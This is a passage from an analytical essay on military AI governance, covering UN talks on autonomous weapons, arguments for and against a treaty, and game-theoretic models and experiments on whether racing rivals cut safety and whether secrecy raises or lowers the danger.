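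The Geneva experts' definition is better than it might have been. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that one influential definition would cover only machines that extend their own abilities beyond what people expect, which excludes most of what armies use. The Geneva definition is much broader. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' last day, the chairman explained that a system counts if it can select and attack targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. Under the American directive, by contrast, a drone with that ability can escape senior review if the military doesn't intend to use the ability. The chairman also said that an operator who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen the target himself, but one who names only a class of targets has left the choice to the machine. A Lancet sent over a wood to attack any artillery it found would therefore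 fall within the definition.

Decision-support systems remain outside it, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra scrutiny for any system that depends on machine learning and helps to decide on lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Their proposal would cover Maven and Lavender.

At the same meeting, Türkiye's delegate said his government would do legal reviews only under its own obligations. Türkiye is not party to Additional Protocol I. He added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. No other delegate answered him in the transcript.

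All of this went to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The News International reported that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules by November, and named the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. Russia's objections over procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week.

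The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and may recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding treaty was "still open". She is right, but decisions still require consensus and the opponents haven't changed their minds.

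### Would a treaty add anything?

Russia's delegate argued against a treaty in September. He said that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them.

This argument has some merit. The old rules are deliberately general so that they cover weapons nobody had thought of in 1977, and a drone that hits the tank it was aimed at is less dangerous to people nearby than an artillery barrage. But this benefit depends on the drone being reliable, so it is hard to argue that autonomous weapons will spare civilians while also getting the word "reliability" removed from the text.

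The ICRC argues that general rules leave too much to be worked out in the field. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers is a lawful target only while it does so, and an autonomous weapon launched during that time may not detect when the bus goes back to carrying passengers. The ICRC would therefore restrict these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and ban weapons that people trigger by their presence. A programme manager can design to such rules much more easily than to an instruction to "take feasible precautions". Austria adds that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way.

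A treaty could still change little. If the countries that want one negotiate it elsewhere, without the consensus rule, the main military powers can stay out. That happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban made such mines disreputable, and most countries gave them up. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia, so a treaty that binds only one side of a rivalry may not last once that side feels threatened.

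A treaty might not apply to development either. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, one of its successes, prohibits states from using or transferring these weapons, but not from developing them in secret. The ICRC wants its proposed ban on anti-personnel systems to cover development and use, but the removal of "design and development" from the experts' text suggests this will be difficult to achieve.

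For secret programmes, the better argument for a treaty is its effect on the people inside them. No foreign inspector would see the weapon, but the army's own lawyer would have a definite rule to cite to a general, and an engineer who knew the programme was breaking it would have a reason to speak up. Both effects depend on the country. A lawyer in Washington or London can refuse to approve a weapon without losing his pension, but such a rule probably helps least in the most secretive states.

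On paper, international rules apply to secret programmes, and one of them applies from the first stage of development. But obeying that rule is left to each state.

| Instrument | Binding? | Development or only use? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Mainly use | No inspection of programmes |
| Article 36 weapon reviews | Yes, for parties to the protocol | Both | No; states review themselves and need not publish |
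| EU AI Act and Council of Europe convention | Yes, but both exempt defence | Neither, for purely military AI | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Both | No |
| REAIM summit document (2026) | No | Both | No; voluntary sharing and visits, subject to national security |
| General Assembly resolutions | No | They call for rules but set none | No |
| Geneva experts' text (2026) | Undecided | Mainly use, since the cuts | No |
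| US-Chinese nuclear statement (2024) | No | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

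## Are the powers racing, and does racing make them cut safety?

No foreign inspector can make a state test its military AI, so each state decides how much to test. Many people think rivalry makes states less willing to test. They claim both that the powers are racing and that racing leads them to cut safety. Budgets, factories and official statements can help show whether there is a race. Support for the idea that racing harms safety comes mostly from mathematical models, along with one experiment and some troubled weapons programmes.

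### What counts as an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race, using a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under that definition, an arms race involves two or more states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. Wallace put ordinary growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 per cent and can reach 25.

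Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. He also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

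His spending figure is now out of date. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request included more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. A rise from $5 billion to $13 billion over about six years is roughly 17 per cent a year before inflation, well inside Wallace's range. But the $5 billion was for AI research, while the $13 billion is for autonomous systems, which may include a lot of ordinary hardware. Wallace was also measuring a country's whole military budget, and $13 billion is less than 2 per cent even of the 2020 budget. Whether an analyst finds a race therefore depends on which spending they measure.

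Nobody can make even this rough calculation for China, because a growth rate needs figures for two dates and the estimate that China spends about as much as the United States gives only a single amount. The Chinese army's public purchase notices can't provide the missing figures, because they seem to cover only a small part of its spending. Since Wallace's test requires abnormal growth on both sides, outsiders can't properly apply it today. Scharre's conclusion was reasonable in 2021, but the public figures are no longer enough to settle the question.

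Scharre did not mean the definition to be reassuring, since he thought the security dilemma could make states rush the testing of new systems whether or not their budgets met any threshold for an arms race. He also accepted that "arms race" fits in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey, which keep adapting to each other without either gaining an advantage.

### A parade and a factory

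The clearest public example of one power reacting to another began with the Beijing parade of September 2025, which led Pentagon officials to conclude that their combat-drone programme was behind China's. American officials then pressed defence companies to speed up. In March 2026, at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio, Anduril began making drones that looked similar to those in the parade, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official said the early start was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

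This fits the security dilemma well. China displayed a weapon at a parade, the Pentagon felt less secure, and an American factory started production early. However, production was already scheduled, so the parade can at most explain why it started early. Even that explanation depends on what unnamed officials said.

The example also does not yet show whether racing led anyone to cut safety. A company can start production three months early by hiring more people or skipping tests, and Frenkel and colleagues do not report which tests the drones had passed. Finding out whether the parade made an accident more likely would require the test plan from before September 2025 and a record of what Anduril and the Pentagon actually did.

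Reactions of this kind can leave both sides worse off even when the weapons work. Scharre's example is Germany, which developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

### Is there a race to superintelligence?

People who talk about an AI race mean more than drones. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The recommendation shows that an official body thought a race was desirable, but it is not evidence that such a programme existed.

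Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race has begun. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying.

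The chip exports are the most persuasive of these points, because a government that believed it was in a race for world dominance would be foolish to sell its rival the equipment. China's public behaviour is weaker evidence, since a government hiding a project would also try to appear relaxed. Still, the evidence in earlier sections contains no positive sign of a hidden Chinese project that is ahead of the commercial laboratories. For now, Rendall and colleagues are probably right that there is no race for superintelligence, although China and the United States are clearly competing over drones and other military systems.

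They fear that talk of a race will start one. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the Americans are racing, they may feel they have to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. They are also Rendall's co-authors, so this isn't an independent second opinion. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, yet both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

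Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They think advocates of racing leave out much of the risk, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war, and overestimate what the winner would gain. They also point out that a state can influence whether its rival races. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. This is a good reply to someone who treats the race as inevitable, though it will be less convincing to a defence minister who has just watched a rival's military parade.

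### How a race might reduce testing

Scharre's worry about testing doesn't depend on superintelligence. Militaries had trouble testing AI even without a rush. A RAND assessment that Congress ordered in 2019 found the Pentagon's processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Nobody knows the accident rate of a technology still in development, so officials who skip a test often can't say how much risk they have added. They may also persuade themselves that the risk is small, as sociologists think happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

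A military project can be rushed at its most dangerous stage and still arrive very late. Scharre uses the F-35 fighter to make this point to people who expect slow bureaucracies to keep militaries from cutting safety. The F-35 went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice", yet the whole programme took 25 years from conception to first deployment.

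The F-35 and the V-22 Osprey are good evidence that schedule pressure can lead a military to build or fly something too early. They are weaker evidence about the effect of foreign rivals, because the V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline, and neither China nor Russia was about to field a tiltrotor. Scharre's examples of self-driving cars and airline autopilots are more relevant, since competition may have contributed to accidents as companies hurried to beat one another to market. But companies, unlike armies, can go bankrupt in a year or two if a competitor gets ahead.

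The most direct evidence about states is Pete Hegseth's order of January 2026, in which he cited rivalry as a reason to accept more risk. But he may have wanted fewer rules anyway and found China a convenient argument, and the order alone doesn't show what he would have done without a rival.

### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what sensible teams racing to build the first very powerful AI would do if cutting safety helped them to win. The teams could equally be states.

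Each state's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. The state then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the state with the higher score wins the race and deploys its AI. The probability that the AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

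A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins. At an enmity of 1, a safe win by its rival is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state can gain by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the states know.

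Suppose that states A and B have full enmity, that capabilities range from 0 to 1, and that neither state knows its own capability or the other's. (The researchers thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) Both states start with the same safety level, s. If A lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s to A and losing is worth nothing, so A gains 0.01 × s. But A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 1/2. Above that level a state gains by cutting safety, and below it a state gains by restoring some, so both choose 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 1/2.

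Now suppose both capabilities are public, and A has 0.9 and B has 0.5. B's score can't exceed 0.5 even if it takes no precautions, so A can choose a safety level of 0.4 and keep its lead. If A chose 0.6 instead, its score would fall to 0.3, and B could overtake it by choosing a safety level of 0.1. B would then have only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, but with full enmity it prefers that to letting A win. So A stays at 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

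In this public case, the winner's safety level equals its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is 2/3. Knowing more makes both states less safe. When enmity is lower, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula in its account of the model.

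If capabilities range from 0 to 2, skill matters more and cutting safety helps less. Blind states then take every precaution, so the chance of disaster is 0. A safety cut of 0.01 would raise A's chance of winning by only 0.005, which is never worth more than the 0.005 it would add to the chance of disaster. When capabilities are public, the leader is more than 1 ahead a quarter of the time and can take every precaution and still win. Otherwise the leader cuts safety, which brings the overall chance of disaster to 5/12.

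There is also a middle case, in which each state knows only its own capability. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two states:

| What the states know | Full enmity, range 0 to 1 | Full enmity, range 0 to 2 | Half enmity, range 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Both capabilities | 2/3 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Armstrong and colleagues highlighted the surprising finding that total ignorance is safest. Secrecy is different, because a state with a secret programme usually has some idea of its own capability and hides it from the rival. This corresponds to the middle row. Compared with openness, hiding makes no difference in the first column, reduces the danger in the second and increases it in the third. Later papers, such as *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu,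 Park and Trager, 2024), model this choice more closely.

In every row of the table, lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster or leaves it unchanged. When both states are blind or both capabilities are public, halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the range of capabilities. This is useful because governments can't do much about how far a technology rewards recklessness, but they can sometimes make it less terrible to come second. Bova and colleagues modelled one way of doing so, in which companies promise beforehand to give away a share of any enormous profits, so that the losers have less to fear. More competitors usually increase the danger. With full enmity and a range of 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 1/2 for two blind states and 4/5 for five.

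These fractions depend on the assumption that capabilities are evenly spread, which the researchers chose because it is easy to work with. A different spread would give different numbers, so the fractions shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model also fits some military AI much better than other kinds. It assumes one finishing line and one winner, which might be roughly true of superintelligence. But a good drone swarm is still useful to a state that fields it a year after its rival, so that state has less reason to gamble on safety.

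The model is also too optimistic in one way, because in it the state that causes a disaster suffers as much as anyone. In many military accidents other people suffer most of the harm, so the state responsible has less reason to be careful than A and B have.

### What people did in an experimental race

Real people may not behave like the states in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other, and both chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

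A Safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

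The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk.

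The researchers had registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither came true. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but there was no significant difference. They also expected people's appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, and it did not. The group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, did take more risks. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the regressions and the discussion agree on the direction.)

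The strongest pattern in the researchers' exploratory analysis was that players copied their rivals. If a player and the rival were roughly level and the player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The result is believable, and experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found similar behaviour. But the players could see each other's choices, which rival defence ministries generally can't do.

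The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is much weaker, though the effect may well be real. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was narrowly statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that didn't separate the situations, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but that result wasn't significant either.

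More fundamentally, the experiment does not prove that racing causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk and kept the competition constant, so they could not compare racers with people developing the same technology alone. Two Unsafe players also earned more per round than two Safe ones, which gave people a reason to choose Unsafe even if they didn't care about winning. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a military accident can hurt both sides and people who belong to neither.

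### Desperate laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give a theoretical reason to worry about states that fall behind. Their model, presented in a preliminary draft, takes place over time, unlike Armstrong's. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. Waiting makes deployment safer, but the rival may win in the meantime. A state that deploys can also choose a weaker version it understands well instead of the most powerful one it can build.

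According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind cuts corners on safety when the rivals are bitter enemies and the gap is small. Helping it catch up would then make a disaster less likely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, it holds back and deploys a risky version of the technology only if it catches up. The paper compares the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is slightly behind may feel that a short cut is the only way to win, while one who is hopelessly behind gives up and one who is level has a fair chance without cheating.

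In this model, a small lead over a bitter rival can be the most dangerous position. American officials often assume that a bigger lead over China is safer, which may be true in the model if the lead is so large that China has no realistic chance. The Pentagon's reaction to the Beijing parade is a mild real example of a state that thought it was slightly behind and hurried.

The model's other main result is about risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something has become safer. Stafford and colleagues consider a case where enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both states can sensibly wait. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader may deploy while the laggard waits. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they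 can.

Suppose engineers reduce the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent. This removes the reason to wait, so with the other settings the researchers chose, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Further improvements do reduce the danger, because by then both states are already deploying as recklessly as they can.

This result is a good reason for governments to be suspicious when a contractor says that a better safety system means a weapon can enter service sooner. It isn't an argument against safety research, though. The researchers assumed that the states would settle on the safest equilibrium available, but real rivals might already have been deploying at 21 per cent, in which case the improvement would help.

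### Does safety really cost speed?

All of this work assumes that a competitor who spends more on safety gets slower or weaker. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and Fernández Domingos and Han give Unsafe players an extra half step. Stafford and colleagues make more powerful versions riskier until a state has fully mastered the technology. None of them tests the assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Armstrong's paper among works that argue for the assumption, but that paper only assumes it, so it isn't independent support.

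It is doubtful that racing makes the powers cut ordinary reliability, because commanders want reliable systems anyway. Scharre also argues that testing is a strength in the long run, even if it takes more time at first. Alignment is often part of making a system useful as well. If most safety work made systems more useful, a race might encourage it.

Safety research may also depend on progress in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out this argument fairly. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems may eventually do some of the research. Slowing down might therefore delay safety work too. But this shows only that some progress helps safety research, not that a state should deploy each new system before researchers have finished their safety work on it.

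The trade-off is most convincing for precautions that do little for everyday performance. Waiting for an officer's approval slows a drone in every fight but helps only when the software has made a mistake. Tests for very rare failures can take months and may find nothing.

Nuclear weapons offer a real case of this kind. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if communications broke down. He knew that this increased the chance of "something foolish down the chain of command". Stafford and colleagues mention a similar choice over locks that require a secret code to fire a nuclear weapon. The locks make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they also add a step that could fail in a war. In both cases, the precaution makes it less certain that the weapons could be used when ordered, and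 making the bombs more reliable would not change that.

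## Does hiding capabilities from a rival raise or lower the danger?

A state that keeps its AI programme secret leaves its rivals to guess how good the programme is. Their guess may frighten them into skipping tests, or it may leave them calmer than the truth would. Armstrong and colleagues are known for finding that information raises the risk, but in their model the effect of hiding a known capability depends on the settings, and later models help to explain why. Misjudgements about the German atomic bomb and Soviet missiles show how a real government behaved when it guessed wrong.

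### A race that luck can decide

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. They keep most of Armstrong's set-up, including the payoffs and the definition of performance as capability minus safety level. A state's expected payoff is its own chance of winning times its own safety level, plus the rival's chance of winning times the rival's safety level times (1 minus enmity).

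In this model a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, because research depends partly on luck, whereas in Armstrong's model the better performer always wins. If A's performance exceeds B's by d, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), a formula economists call a contest function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, performance makes no difference and each state wins half the time. With a lead of 0.5, A wins about 62 per cent of the time if m is 1, and over 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

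Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows what will work, and high when a new technology improves on an old one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could predict what extra effort would achieve. Within a few years the Americans could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and they drastically increased funding.

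Decisiveness, m, determines how much a state gains by reducing safety. Suppose A and B have full enmity and equal capabilities, and both know it. If m is 10, a cut of 0.01 in A's safety level raises its chance of winning by about 0.025. At a safety level of s, that gain is worth 0.025 × s. As in Armstrong's model, A also loses 0.005 from the cut, because disaster becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.2. Both states settle at that level, where the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If m is 1, the same cut raises A's chance of winning by only 0.0025. The gain is then always smaller than the loss of 0.005, so both states take every precaution.

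### Close rivals and distant ones

If m stays at 10 but both states learn that A's capability is 0.8 higher than B's, A can take more care over safety. The formulas give A a safety level of about 0.73 and B one of about 0.12, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 35 per cent. B is still reckless, but it now wins only about one race in seven.

When rival states reveal their capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close.

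If both states hide their capabilities, neither can react to the gap between them. A strong state thinks it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one thinks it is probably behind and takes less. The worst case is a race between two weak states, because whichever wins has taken few precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is, on balance, safer than hiding capabilities unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, hiding becomes safer once decisiveness (m) passes 6, the level at which a side with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time. This threshold would change with other settings.

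When rival states know that their capabilities are equal, they cut safety to gain a tiny lead. Once luck matters enough that a tiny lead no longer guarantees a win, they have no reason to cut safety and quickly restore their precautions. States that cannot see each other's capabilities never knew whether a tiny lead would help, so they restore safety more slowly. This explains the disagreement with Armstrong, in whose model the smallest lead always wins. Openness looks more dangerous under that assumption than under any other.

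It is hard to say where military AI falls on this scale, and the researchers admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure. A race to build a drone that improves on last year's model might count as decisive, but they also expect enmity to be low in races for things like the next generation of fighter jets, since coming second does a state little harm. The combination that favours hiding is a decisive race between bitter enemies. The last stretch of a race to superintelligence might be like that, if such a race ever took place.

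In the model, if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, whether or not they can see each other's capabilities. This is because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Rival armies that both test and field autonomous weapons are in roughly this position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that states guess sensibly when capabilities are hidden. Neither state knows the other's capability, but both know the range of possible values and how likely each one is. The model leaves out intelligence services that consistently overestimate a rival and governments that bluff.

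### A halt that nobody can see

Secrecy can hide restraint as well as progress. If one country quietly stops work on a dangerous system, its rival doesn't know and so has no reason to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this problem with a model of two firms.

Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. Better technology raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. But as long as either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Early in the race, the profits from advancing outweigh this risk whatever the rival does. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each sees the other's decisions immediately, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

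Now suppose A stops but B takes time to learn of it. Until then, B keeps pulling ahead and may cause a disaster that ruins A too. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They may also both stop, since either pattern can sustain itself.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, if their unit of time is a year, disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. Endless racing can sustain itself only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive. Rivals who face such a great danger, and who each know the other is rational, can therefore avoid endless racing even with poor information.

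Distrust makes the problem much harder. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop whatever happens. The outcome then depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops will probably find that its rival does not.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at once or may never stop. Neither will stop first, but each will stop on an agreed date if it expects the other to do the same.
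- With high trust, stopping first can be worthwhile. There is then an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever, and doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts this limit to a quarter.

Getting news of a rival's actions sooner can make an agreement to stop racing less stable, unless the news arrives very quickly. Suppose A and B have agreed to stop on 1 January. A could break the agreement and stop only when it sees that B has stopped. If the news takes years, waiting is dangerous because A has to keep racing in the meantime. If the news takes months, waiting is less dangerous, so both A and B are tempted to do it and the agreement collapses. If the news is faster still, A can safely stop first, because a rational B will soon see it and follow.

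In the same example, suppose each firm gives the other only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. An agreement to stop together can hold if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. Between that and about seven months, both firms race until disaster. Below seven months, stopping first starts to become worthwhile. Even with instant news, there could still be a chance of up to 30 per cent that two rational firms would race forever. (The firms can stop with so little trust only because the example makes racing so dangerous. A milder danger would require more trust.)

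If the same holds for states, a government can't assume that seeing somewhat more of its rival's programme makes both sides safer. Better satellites or more spies might give each side just enough information to wait for the other to go first.

### A lead built in private

A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. It adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible only once the leader goes above it.

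Firms that race always develop at top speed, while firms that pace each other advance only along the threshold and so face no risk once they have reached it together. If one firm is ahead when the other starts catching up, the leader may find it worthwhile to wait.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops at top speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does. The safety threshold rises at half the top speed. Compared with pacing, racing together adds 0.5 to the growth rate of both firms' profits. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is lower than 0.5, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms jointly, so they won't keep to a plan to pace forever.

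Racing while the rival's speed stays the same adds 1 to a firm's growth rate. If the disaster rate is above 1, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing, so racing cannot last. If the rate is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

So competitors are easier to restrain when the technology is more dangerous, but this assumes they know how dangerous it is. Rendall and colleagues warn that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and two states that hide their test results from each other are more likely to disagree. Fudenberg and Koh also found an exception in their first paper. If the danger continues after both firms stop, a uniformly higher risk can prolong the race, because the firms have less left to lose.

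The second paper also considers firms whose internal models are ahead of those they have released. A firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can therefore work at top speed for the whole lag before its rival notices. If the threshold rises at half the top speed, a lag of one year gives the cheat a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. Even if the rival then races, it can't develop faster than the cheat, so it never catches up. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting because it gives a larger lead.

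The lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. With the same settings and a constant disaster rate of 0.6 once the threshold is passed, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.09 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.8, the limit rises to about 0.35. Below 0.5 no lag is short enough, and at 1 or above pacing can survive any lag. In this model, hiding progress does harm when the danger is moderate, because the firms can then cooperate only if each can quickly catch the other cheating.

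Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators track their unreleased models, which would shorten the lag. A defence ministry would find this much harder to accept than a company.

The two papers disagree about whether a little more openness can hurt. In the second paper it never does, because each firm assumes the other is rational. Much therefore depends on how deeply American and Chinese leaders distrust each other. If each thinks the other would never stop, the first paper's warning about partial openness applies.

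Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes that the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is plausible for a catastrophe that would ruin both countries, but much less so for an autonomous drone attacking a bus, because the attack does little harm to the state that launched the drone.

Neither paper tests its predictions on real behaviour, and the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't test them either, because its players could see each other's choices.

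### The German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues see the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as a case in which ignorance of a rival encouraged risk. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The project's team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test explosion, Trinity. In this account, the government put development first partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

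Germany never built an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such a weapon might be possible. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

If the Americans had seen how far behind the Germans were, they would have had less reason to hurry, and some might not have started at all. This supports the idea that rivals compete less when they know one is far ahead.

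The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. The Americans knew that no German bomb was coming when they took the risk that had worried Teller. The war with Japan and the momentum of an enormous project probably mattered more by then.

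Secrecy helps explain why the United States entered the race and hurried, but not why it carried on. A government may start a dangerous programme because it fears a rival, then finish it for other reasons.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959.

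Khrushchev apparently hoped that the Americans would think they had lost the race and give way to Soviet demands. Instead they built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that they had badly overestimated the Soviet arsenal, which had 4 missiles to their 40.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took a risky path because it believed it was behind and couldn't check whether it was. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing its actual capabilities. This seems a reasonable reading of the years up to 1961. Without secrecy, the Soviet Union also couldn't have bluffed about its strength, because anyone could have counted its missiles.

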